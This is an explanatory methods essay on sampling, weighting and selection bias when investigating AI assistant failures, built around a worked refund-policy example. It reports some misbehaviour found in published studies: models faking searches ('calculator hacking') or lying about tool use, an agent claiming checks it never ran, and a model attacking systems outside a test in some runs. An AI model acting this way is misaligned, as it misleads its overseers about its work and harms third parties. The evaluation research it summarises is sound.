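In a matched design, the investigator pairs each failing conversation with a successful one about the same product, in the same language and from the same week. Suppose that in 36 of 100 pairs the policy lookup failed only in the failing conversation, and in 3 pairs it failed only in the successful one. The odds of an invented policy are then about 36/3 = 12 times as high after a failed lookup. The investigator can't use this sample to estimate how often the assistant fails, because half of it is failures by design. Nor can they tell whether the assistant fails more often on lamps than on sofas, because the product is the same within each pair.

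### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

A stratified sample over-represents some conversations, and the investigator can correct for this if they know by how much. The *inverse-probability estimator* weights each sampled case by one over its chance of selection:

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *y* is 1 if conversation *i* is a failure and 0 otherwise, π is the conversation's chance of selection, and *N̂* is the estimated number of failures in the logs. A failure that had a 1 in 5 chance of selection is weighted as five failures, because on average four others like it were left out. To estimate the share of failures with a particular cause, the investigator adds up the weights of the failures with that cause and divides by the total weight of all failures.

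Suppose the shop has 1,000,000 conversations, and a classifier has flagged 1,000 of them. Half of the flagged conversations are failures, as are 0.2% of the rest. The investigator doesn't know these rates, and reads 200 flagged and 2,000 unflagged conversations. On average, the results will look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the logs | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Failures in the logs | 500 | 1,998 |
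| Conversations read | 200 | 2,000 |
| Failures found | 100 | 4 |
| Weight of each | 5 | 499.5 |
| Estimated failures | 500 | 1,998 |

Of the 104 failures found, 100 are flagged, so without weights the classifier appears to catch 96% of failures. With weights, the share is 500/2,498, or 20%, even though half of the classifier's flags are correct.

Medical researchers make the same mistake when they check a program that searches health records for patients with a disease. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers check 50 flagged patients and 50 others, and find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the others. Among the reviewed patients, the program seems to catch 94% of cases, but the corrected figure for all 1,100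 is 62%.

### An estimate that rests on four cases

The 20% is right on average, but it depends almost entirely on the four unflagged failures. The table shows the estimate the investigator would get after finding a different number of them:

| Unflagged failures found | Estimated share of failures that the classifier flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 14% |
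| 10 | 9% |

When the expected number of failures is four, the investigator will find two or fewer about 24% of the time. If the investigator finds four in 2,000 conversations, an exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.05% to 0.51%. The logs could therefore contain between 545 and 5,100 unflagged failures, and the classifier could be flagging anywhere from 9% to 48% of all failures. These ranges ignore the much smaller uncertainty about the flagged group.

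Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same problem in medical screening, where few patients with a normal result have a biopsy. In their example, doctors biopsy 40 such patients. If the biopsies find one cancer instead of two, the estimated share of cancers that the screening test catches rises from 77% to 87%. In their simulated studies of 5,000 patients, only 10% of whom had the definitive test, the 95% confidence intervals for the screening test's accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time. They computed these intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, which can't produce a missed case if the original sample contains none.

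Dobi and colleagues monitor this kind of problem with the *effective sample size*, which, like the design effect, comes from Kish. If the cases have weights *a*, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum a_i\right)^2}{\sum a_i^2}$$

All 2,200 conversations together have an effective size of about 2,000, but the effective size of the 104 failures is only 2,498² / (100 × 5² + 4 × 499.5²), or about 6. An investigator who wants to describe the typical failure therefore has the equivalent of about six cases.

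Reading more unflagged conversations would narrow the estimate. With 50,000 of them, the investigator would find about 100 failures, and the interval would shrink to about 17–24%. A language model can read that many, though few people would. Pinterest uses one to label its samples, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much as relying on human reviewers.

The labels then need checking, because even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. If the labelling model catches a share *r* of the real failures and wrongly marks a share *f* of the good conversations, the measured failure rate is

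$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1 - \theta)$$

With a true rate θ of 0.2%, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.28%. The model would mark about 140 of the 50,000 conversations, including 50 in which nothing went wrong. An investigator who traced a circuit on all 140 would be averaging over those 50 too. A person could reread the 140 and remove the false alarms, but that wouldn't recover the 10 failures that the model missed.

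If the classifier gives a risk score rather than a flag, the investigator can also sample conversations in proportion to the score. Pinterest weights each item by its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The score affects only which items are sampled, not how they are labelled. The constant keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, which is essential because reweighting the sample afterwards can't correct for conversations that could never have been selected.

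### If the two groups fail for different reasons

The classifier may well be better at recognising one cause than another. Suppose it flags conversations in which a tool returned an error. The flagged failures then come from failed policy lookups, and the unflagged ones from an outdated policy page. In the earlier example of two mixed causes, connection A had an effect of 0.80 after a failed lookup and connection B had an effect of 0.70 with an outdated page, and neither had any effect in the other situation. With those numbers, averaging over the 104 failures gives:

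| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of A | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Average effect of B | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness of a circuit that scores 0.9 on failed lookups and 0 on outdated pages | 0.87 | 0.18 |

Without weights, the investigator would drop B and report a faithful circuit for invented policies, although it explains only a fifth of them.

The weighted averages give a better idea of which connection matters more often, but they still mix two mechanisms. The investigator should therefore trace a separate circuit for each group and use the weights only to estimate what share of failures each circuit explains. In this case, the circuit for failed lookups would explain between 9% and 48% of the failures.

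Four unflagged failures are too few to identify a circuit, and a less common mechanism could easily be missing from them. The investigator could find more failures by searching the logs for answers that quote the outdated page. These don't have to be representative, because they are used to study a mechanism, but the estimate of how common that mechanism is should still come from the random sample. The search finds only failures that resemble the four already known.

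If each group's circuit also works on the other group's prompts, the unweighted sample does much less harm. The explanation would be about the same with or without weighting, and only the estimated number of failures would be wrong.

### Replaying ordinary traffic through a new model

The largest published test of uniform sampling comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI and wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave before anyone outside the company used it. Their method, *deployment simulation*, works like this:

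1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it. The part they keep is the *prefix*.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. Have another model label each response for every known kind of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
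6. After release, measure real traffic in the same way and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier GPT-5 models. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about tools.

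They compared the simulation with what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts chosen because they had caused failures before. These cover only nine of the 20 content categories. The main comparison was whether each method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common with the next model. For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of such changes.

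The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about one time in 32. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed on any of the hard prompts, so the prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. This is decent evidence for uniform sampling, but weaker than the overall figures of 92% and 54% suggest.

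The simulated conversations were also realistic enough that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

### Where the forecasts failed

Forecasting the actual rate is harder than forecasting the direction of a change. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which means predicting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the real number is 10. Some errors were much larger.

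Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The data didn't support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). A few categories mattered most, as these rates per 100,000 responses show:

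| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

The researchers point out that the simulation was closer than a forecast of "no change" for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is encouraging, but part of the simulation's advantage is built in, because a "no change" forecast is necessarily wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories. A forecaster also doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

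The researchers also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the hard prompts. It did for 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047), but they don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of from the period they studied. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they later found that an automated search of simulated responses would have revealed it before that model's release. So the method could reveal the behaviour in one model and still badly underestimate its rate in a later one.

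To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real traffic, which allowed two comparisons:

- The rate in these replays against the rate in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The model and the prefixes match, so any difference comes from the environment, such as a search tool that works differently in the simulation.
- The rate in these replays against the rate when GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. The model and the environment match, so any difference comes from the prefixes.

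Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the responses with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this.

This suggests that an investigator needs more than a representative sample of prompts if the reproduction doesn't closely match the production environment. The calculator forecast was wrong by a factor of 21 even though the prompts were close to ideal. The result may not apply to every product, because OpenAI was replacing one chat model with a similar one, and people probably used both in much the same way.

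Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change files and send messages. The researchers had a language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked another model to tell real and simulated runs apart. When the simulating model had these resources, the judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when it didn't. Guessing at random would give 50%.

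The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the same approach on 54,218 internal coding tasks for its next major model. GPT-6 Astra got 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor got 73 on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so some of the gap may be due to Astra itself. On tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour.

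### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside investigators usually can't sample a company's logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could substitute for those logs. Between April 2023 and May 2024, WildChat's creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats.

Three GPT-5 models each wrote new final responses to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The failure rates estimated from these responses differed from real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. WildChat is therefore useful for roughly ranking failures by how common they are, but it is a weak basis for saying that one model is safer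 than another.

Outside investigators also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. Without the reasoning, the error for the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, though the difference could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used two additional models to look more closely at where WildChat fails. About 67% of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the other categories. WildChat prompts did elicit calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, so a public dataset can reveal some failures that didn't exist when people wrote the prompts.

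WildChat would be a poor substitute for production logs in investigating the invented refund policy. It lacks the shop's system prompt and policy lookup, and reweighting the conversations can't correct for that. Customer-service conversations from another shop, run with the original shop's prompt and tools, would probably be a closer match.

### Conversations that never reach the sample

Even a company's own investigators can't sample everything. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, business accounts, OpenAI's developer interface and the coding agent Codex (except in the tool experiment). They say their rates best represent the remaining traffic. A shop's support assistant would normally use the developer interface,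 so its conversations would not have been in the main sample.

Privacy filters can also change the conversations that remain in the sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a higher rate of fabricated facts in simulated traffic than for the previous model, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details caused some false alarms. In the refund case, a filter might replace the purchase date with a placeholder. The assistant would then not know that the customer bought the lamp 40 days ago, and might appear to invent a date. If the law allows it, the shop could run a few hundred conversations on its own systems, with and without the filter, and share only the two failure rates.

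The investigator also has to decide whether one case is a message, a conversation or a customer. OpenAI's researchers sampled user messages, so a conversation with 20 messages was 20 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. Suppose one customer of the shop starts 30 conversations to try to get a longer return period, and the assistant invents a policy in all of them. That makes 30 failing conversations but only one affected customer. Because the conversations share a customer and a goal, they also give much less information than 30 independent ones would, which statisticians call the design effect. To answer questions about customers, the investigator could sample one random conversation from each. To estimate the share of *conversations* that fail from that sample, they would have to multiply each conversation's weight by the number of conversations that customer had.

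Traffic also changes over time. For most of the categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt during the same period may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best basis for a forecast.

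An incident investigation should sample from the period when the failures happened. If the shop's policy page went out of date on 1 March, a sample from February contains no failures caused by the outdated page, and a sample from the whole year understates how common they were in March. The investigator can estimate both the yearly rate and the change in March by treating each week as a separate group with its own weights.

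### When to use deliberately hard prompts

Hard prompts are the right choice when a failure is too rare to show up reliably in a sample of ordinary traffic but serious enough that even a few cases matter. OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

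The GPT-6 Astra card reports that none of the 54,218 replayed coding tasks produced a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. The UK AI Security Institute instead put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests that were hard to pass and seemed to have been left connected to the internet by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected the model's behaviour. Still, a uniform sample of office coding tasks would have been very unlikely to reveal these attacks.

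Hard prompts are also useful for tracing a mechanism, which requires many examples of failure, and for checking whether a fix works on the cases that led to it.

The Challenging Prompts can't show how often a failure happens in real use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment on 21% of the Challenging Prompts for that category and in 0.063% of real responses, a ratio of about 330. For sexual content the ratio was about 60, so no single factor would convert one rate to the other. For extremism, the model never failed on the Challenging Prompts but failed about five times per 100,000 real responses.

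Some searches that deliberately favour risky prompts avoid this problem by recording how much more likely they made each one. The investigator can then weight the results back to normal traffic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to responses. Its method pauses while the model is writing, groups the unfinished responses, and devotes more of the remaining computing to the groups that seem informative about the rare outcome. The paper describes research on such rare events as still at an early stage. Prompts written by hand or remembered from an earlier incident can't be weighted back to normal traffic, because their chance of selection is unknown.

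Prompts chosen because an old model failed on them also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the old model fails 10% of the time on each of 100 prompts, and the investigator collected them because it had failed once on each. A new model that is no better will fail on about 10 of them, which looks like a 90% improvement. The investigator can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old model on the same prompts, since it should also fail on only about 10.

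## What a few reproduced failures can show about all incidents

Even a well-drawn sample of logs doesn't guarantee a representative set of explanations. An investigator can explain a failure only if someone notices and reports it, the logs retain it, the investigator can reproduce it, and the interpretability tool works on the mechanism behind it. A random sample of logs can include unreported failures, but the later conditions still apply.

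A filter that removes failures at the same rate regardless of cause only makes the sample smaller, but one that removes failures with some causes more often than others also makes the sample unrepresentative.

### A worked example with three causes

Suppose the furniture shop's investigator has a random sample of 200 conversations in which the assistant gave a wrong return period. Unknown to the investigator, there are three causes:

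- The policy lookup failed. This is easy to replay because the log contains the error.
- The policy page was outdated. The shop has since overwritten it, so the investigator can restore the old text for only some conversations.
- Rounding on a busy server tipped a near tie between "30" and "60". This hardly ever recurs on a quiet machine.

| Cause | Failures | Share of failures | Reproducible | Reproduced | Share of reproduced |
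|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed lookup | 120 | 60% | 90% | 108 | 85% |
| Outdated page | 60 | 30% | 30% | 18 | 14% |
| Server rounding | 20 | 10% | 5% | 1 | 1% |
| Total | 200 | 100% | | 127 | 100% |

In general, if cause *k* produces a share *p* of all failures and the investigator can reproduce a share *r* of those, its share of the reproduced failures is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k r_k}{\sum_j p_j r_j}$$

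For the failed lookup, this is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.09 + 0.005) = 0.85. If *r* were the same for every cause, it would cancel out and the shares wouldn't change, even if the investigator could reproduce only one failure in 20.

The same formula applies to the whole chain of filters if *r* is the chance of passing all of them. Differences at each filter multiply, so a cause that is twice as likely as another to pass each of five filters ends up over-represented relative to the other by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a similar chain for public incident databases and note that its biases multiply. Biases can also partly cancel, as when a failure that customers notice easily is hard to reproduce.

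### The chance of missing a cause

If a cause accounts for a share *p* of cases, the probability that *n* independent draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The server fault accounts for 10% of all failures, so the probability that ten random failures include no case of it is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. It accounts for only 0.8% of reproduced failures, so for ten of those the probability is 0.992¹⁰, or 0.92. To have a 95% chance of including the fault at least once, an investigator needs 29 random failures or about 380 reproduced ones.

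The formula also works in reverse. Suppose that none of *n* cases has a certain cause. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest share that the cause could still have, at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This rule of thumb is called the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limits given earlier for the 9.11 repair and the shutdown tests also come from it. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. With ten cases, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

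Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents. If the ten cases came from two customers who each ran into a single fault five times, *n* would be closer to 2, and the chance of missing a cause with a 10% share would be about 0.81.

They also assume that the investigator would have recognised the cause if it had been there. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials, where a count of zero adverse effects means little unless the researchers looked for them thoroughly.

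The assumption most likely to be wrong here is that the cases come from the population the claim is about. The table shows how common an unseen cause could be among all failures. The last column applies if the investigator can reproduce 5% of the failures with that cause and 70% of the others, as in the example.

| Cases examined, none with the cause | Upper limit if the cases are random failures | Upper limit if they are reproduced failures |
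|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 83% |
| 30 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 12% |

A hundred reproduced failures therefore rule out slightly less than ten randomly chosen failures would. In practice the investigator can't compute the last column, because nobody knows how reproducible an undiscovered cause is.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against estimating how common these side effects are from voluntary reports. It recommends applying the rule of three to the patients in the original trials instead, even though this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

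### Failures that people notice and report

In the refund case, a customer who was promised 60 days discovers the mistake when the shop refuses the refund. A customer who was told 14 days keeps the lamp and may never learn that the real limit was 30. If the too-long and too-short periods have different causes, complaints will mostly reveal the causes of the too-long ones.

Bug reports from software agents provide evidence of this effect. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies 255 reports from two coding agents and two toolkits for building agents. All the bugs depended on how the surrounding software handled a particular response from the model. The largest group, with 108 reports, was silent errors, where the agent seemed to finish normally but the result was wrong. In one, OpenAI's Codex described checks it had supposedly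 run in a browser, but the user had never given it access to the necessary tools, and the log contained no such calls.

A bug's visibility depended strongly on what triggered it. The error was silent in 54 of 67 reports (81%) where the model ignored an instruction, but in only 9 of 62 (15%) where it gave a tool an unexpected value. Most of the remaining 53 involved a crash, an error message or an endless loop of retries.

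Silent errors are probably even more common among bugs that nobody reported. Chen and colleagues also kept only reports with enough comments or a proposed fix, which removed 73% of the candidates. The report with the most engagement, including 81 comments, was about a crash.

Public incident databases are also selective because they rely mainly on the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the press prefers surprising or controversial cases, and that nearly all the reports in the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, are in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which uses 1,901 incidents, reports that large companies are over-represented. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that two major databases define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up slowly rarely appears. For example, a model that gradually comes to agree with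 everything a user believes is less likely to be in a database than one that produces a single shocking answer.

These papers mention the biases as limitations but don't measure them. Mengesha and colleagues give a rough idea of the scale for one type of failure, US chatbot conversations in which the model encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, six of which described individual cases. They estimate that about 4 million such conversations took place that year.

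The estimate could easily be much too high, because it extends OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and uses failure rates that OpenAI measured on especially difficult conversations. But even if the true number were 100 times smaller, there would be 40,000 conversations, compared with six individual cases. Some gap is expected, since most such conversations don't lead to an event a newspaper would cover. The six cases may be very useful for studying the worst outcomes, but they can't show what usually goes wrong in the other conversations.

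Changes in the number of reported incidents are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects public attention to AI to increase reporting and growing familiarity with AI to reduce it.

### Failures that investigators can find and reproduce

The filters can affect one another. Anthropic explained in its postmortem on its three 2025 bugs that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). A failure that nobody reported was therefore also harder to examine and reproduce.

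When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. It partly blames two unrelated changes for hiding the bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning. One was an experiment that ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples, which suggests that a fault is more likely to be fixed if users can demonstrate it.

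In conventional software, too, the reproducibility of a failure varies with its cause. Of 520 software faults described in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021), 61.4% could be repeated under definite conditions, while 36.5% had causes so complex that they seemed random. Someone who studies only reproducible failures will see mostly the first kind.

Some failures can't be reproduced because the report was mistaken, not because the cause is hidden. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (2021) attributes 14% of the non-reproducible bugs it studied to false alarms. In the refund case, the customer may have misread the answer.

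### Failures that the tool can explain

The last filter is the interpretability tool. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used *attribution graphs* to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output token and how they influenced each other. The researchers build it by replacing the model's neurons with features from a separately trained network, which only approximates the original model.

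"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. It describes its published examples as success cases and as a biased sample shaped by the limits of the tools. This rough figure comes from prompts that researchers chose and a model from 2024, so it doesn't predict how many incidents an investigator could explain with newer tools. But it does show that published explanations can leave out many prompts that the method failed to explain well.

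The tool also worked better on some mechanisms than on others. The original graphs showed that information had moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads had picked the earlier token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, the model completes a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt" by adding "Sally". The original graph showed only that the model had drawn on the earlier "Sally". An extended method, published four months later, showed that the attention heads responded to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

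In the refund case, an investigator using the original method might trace how the assistant produced a typical return period after a failed lookup. If the assistant had instead copied "60" from an outdated page that listed several numbers, the graph would show where the number came from but not why the model chose it. The investigator might then publish the first explanation and set the other conversations aside.

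Researchers can also mistake a limitation of their tool for a fact about the model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, either the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the tool had no feature for the planned word, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

Accident researchers described a similar effect well before these tools existed. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. Each manual has an *accident model*, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions, and that these causes then become the problems to fix. They didn't compare investigations of the same accident, so their work explains how the effect arises but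 not how large it is. The effect seems likely to apply to AI incidents too. Someone trained to trace features will probably look for the cause of a wrong answer in the features, even if the real cause is a faulty server.

The recommended fixes aren't a reliable record of the causes either. In a follow-up study, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examine how factors other than an accident's causes determine which fixes investigators recommend.

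### What a single case can establish

A single case can be enough to show that a model sometimes does something. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This one poem is good evidence that the model sometimes plans ahead, but it would take many more poems to show that it *usually* does.

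If the AI invented a policy in even one conversation where the lookup worked, then failed lookups don't cause all the invented policies. Reproducing a failure once also shows that it can happen, which may be enough reason to add a safeguard if the consequences are serious.

The explanation of the single case still has to be right. Barez and colleagues caution that it's hard to tell whether a computation found in a model is enough to produce the behaviour or only does so together with others. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they studied. One case can therefore prove that a mechanism exists and contributes to the behaviour without proving that it works alone.

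A single case can explain many failures if they share one fault and there is independent evidence of that fault. Once Anthropic's engineers had found the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, they could tell from the code, without a random sample of sessions, that it affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.7 also found the bug by reviewing the code changes alongside related code. However, the bug explained only some of the complaints.

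The outdated policy page could be similar. If an archived copy contains "60 days" and the logs record which conversations retrieved it, the investigator can count the exposed conversations without reproducing any of them. A circuit is harder to generalise from, because other prompts may depend on different parts of the network.

### How to state the scope of a finding

A good scope statement specifies which failures a finding covers. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) lacks part of this information. It reports that language models often made up justifications for another system's wrong actions, for example in 16 of 20 cases. But the researchers acknowledge that their logs don't fully record how they selected the cases, so they can't tell how much of the high rate comes from the models and how much from the selection.

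For the 200 failures in the worked example, suppose the investigator used 87 of the reproduced conversations to find the mechanism and kept the other 40 for testing. The scope statement could then look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 127 reproduced conversations about returns, on the original model version with recorded tool outputs |
| How they were chosen | a random sample of 200 failures from the March logs, keeping every conversation that failed again within 20 runs |
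| Held-out failures explained | 34 of 40 |
| Failures left unexplained | 19 that reproduced and 73 that didn't |

The investigator should set the held-out failures aside before looking for a mechanism, and decide in advance what counts as explaining a failure. For a circuit, the test might be whether replacing its activations with those from a successful lookup stops the model from inventing a policy. Explaining 34 of the 40 held-out failures gives a rate of 85%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 94%. This rate applies only to reproducible failures, because the held-out conversations passed the same filters as the others.

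The investigator can give a range for the mechanism's share of all 200 failures. The mechanism explains 108 of the reproduced failures. If it caused none of the 73 that didn't reproduce, its share is 108/200, or 54%, and if it caused all of them, its share is 181/200, or about 91%. The true share in the example is 60%. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about the failures that the investigator couldn't reproduce. If the log sample is uneven, the investigator also has to weight the cases.

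Mengesha and colleagues suggest a sentence pattern that makes the population explicit by naming who or what is at risk, the exposure, the harmful event and the period. For the shop, the question could be "Among customers who asked the assistant about returns, how many received a wrong return period in March?" A finding about 127 reproduced conversations isn't enough to answer that question.

The unexplained failures can still provide evidence. The investigator could group the 19 that reproduced by likely mechanism and compare the logs of the 73 others with those of the 127. If unusually many of the 73 involved retrieving the policy page, or came from the busiest hours of the day, that would suggest where to look next.
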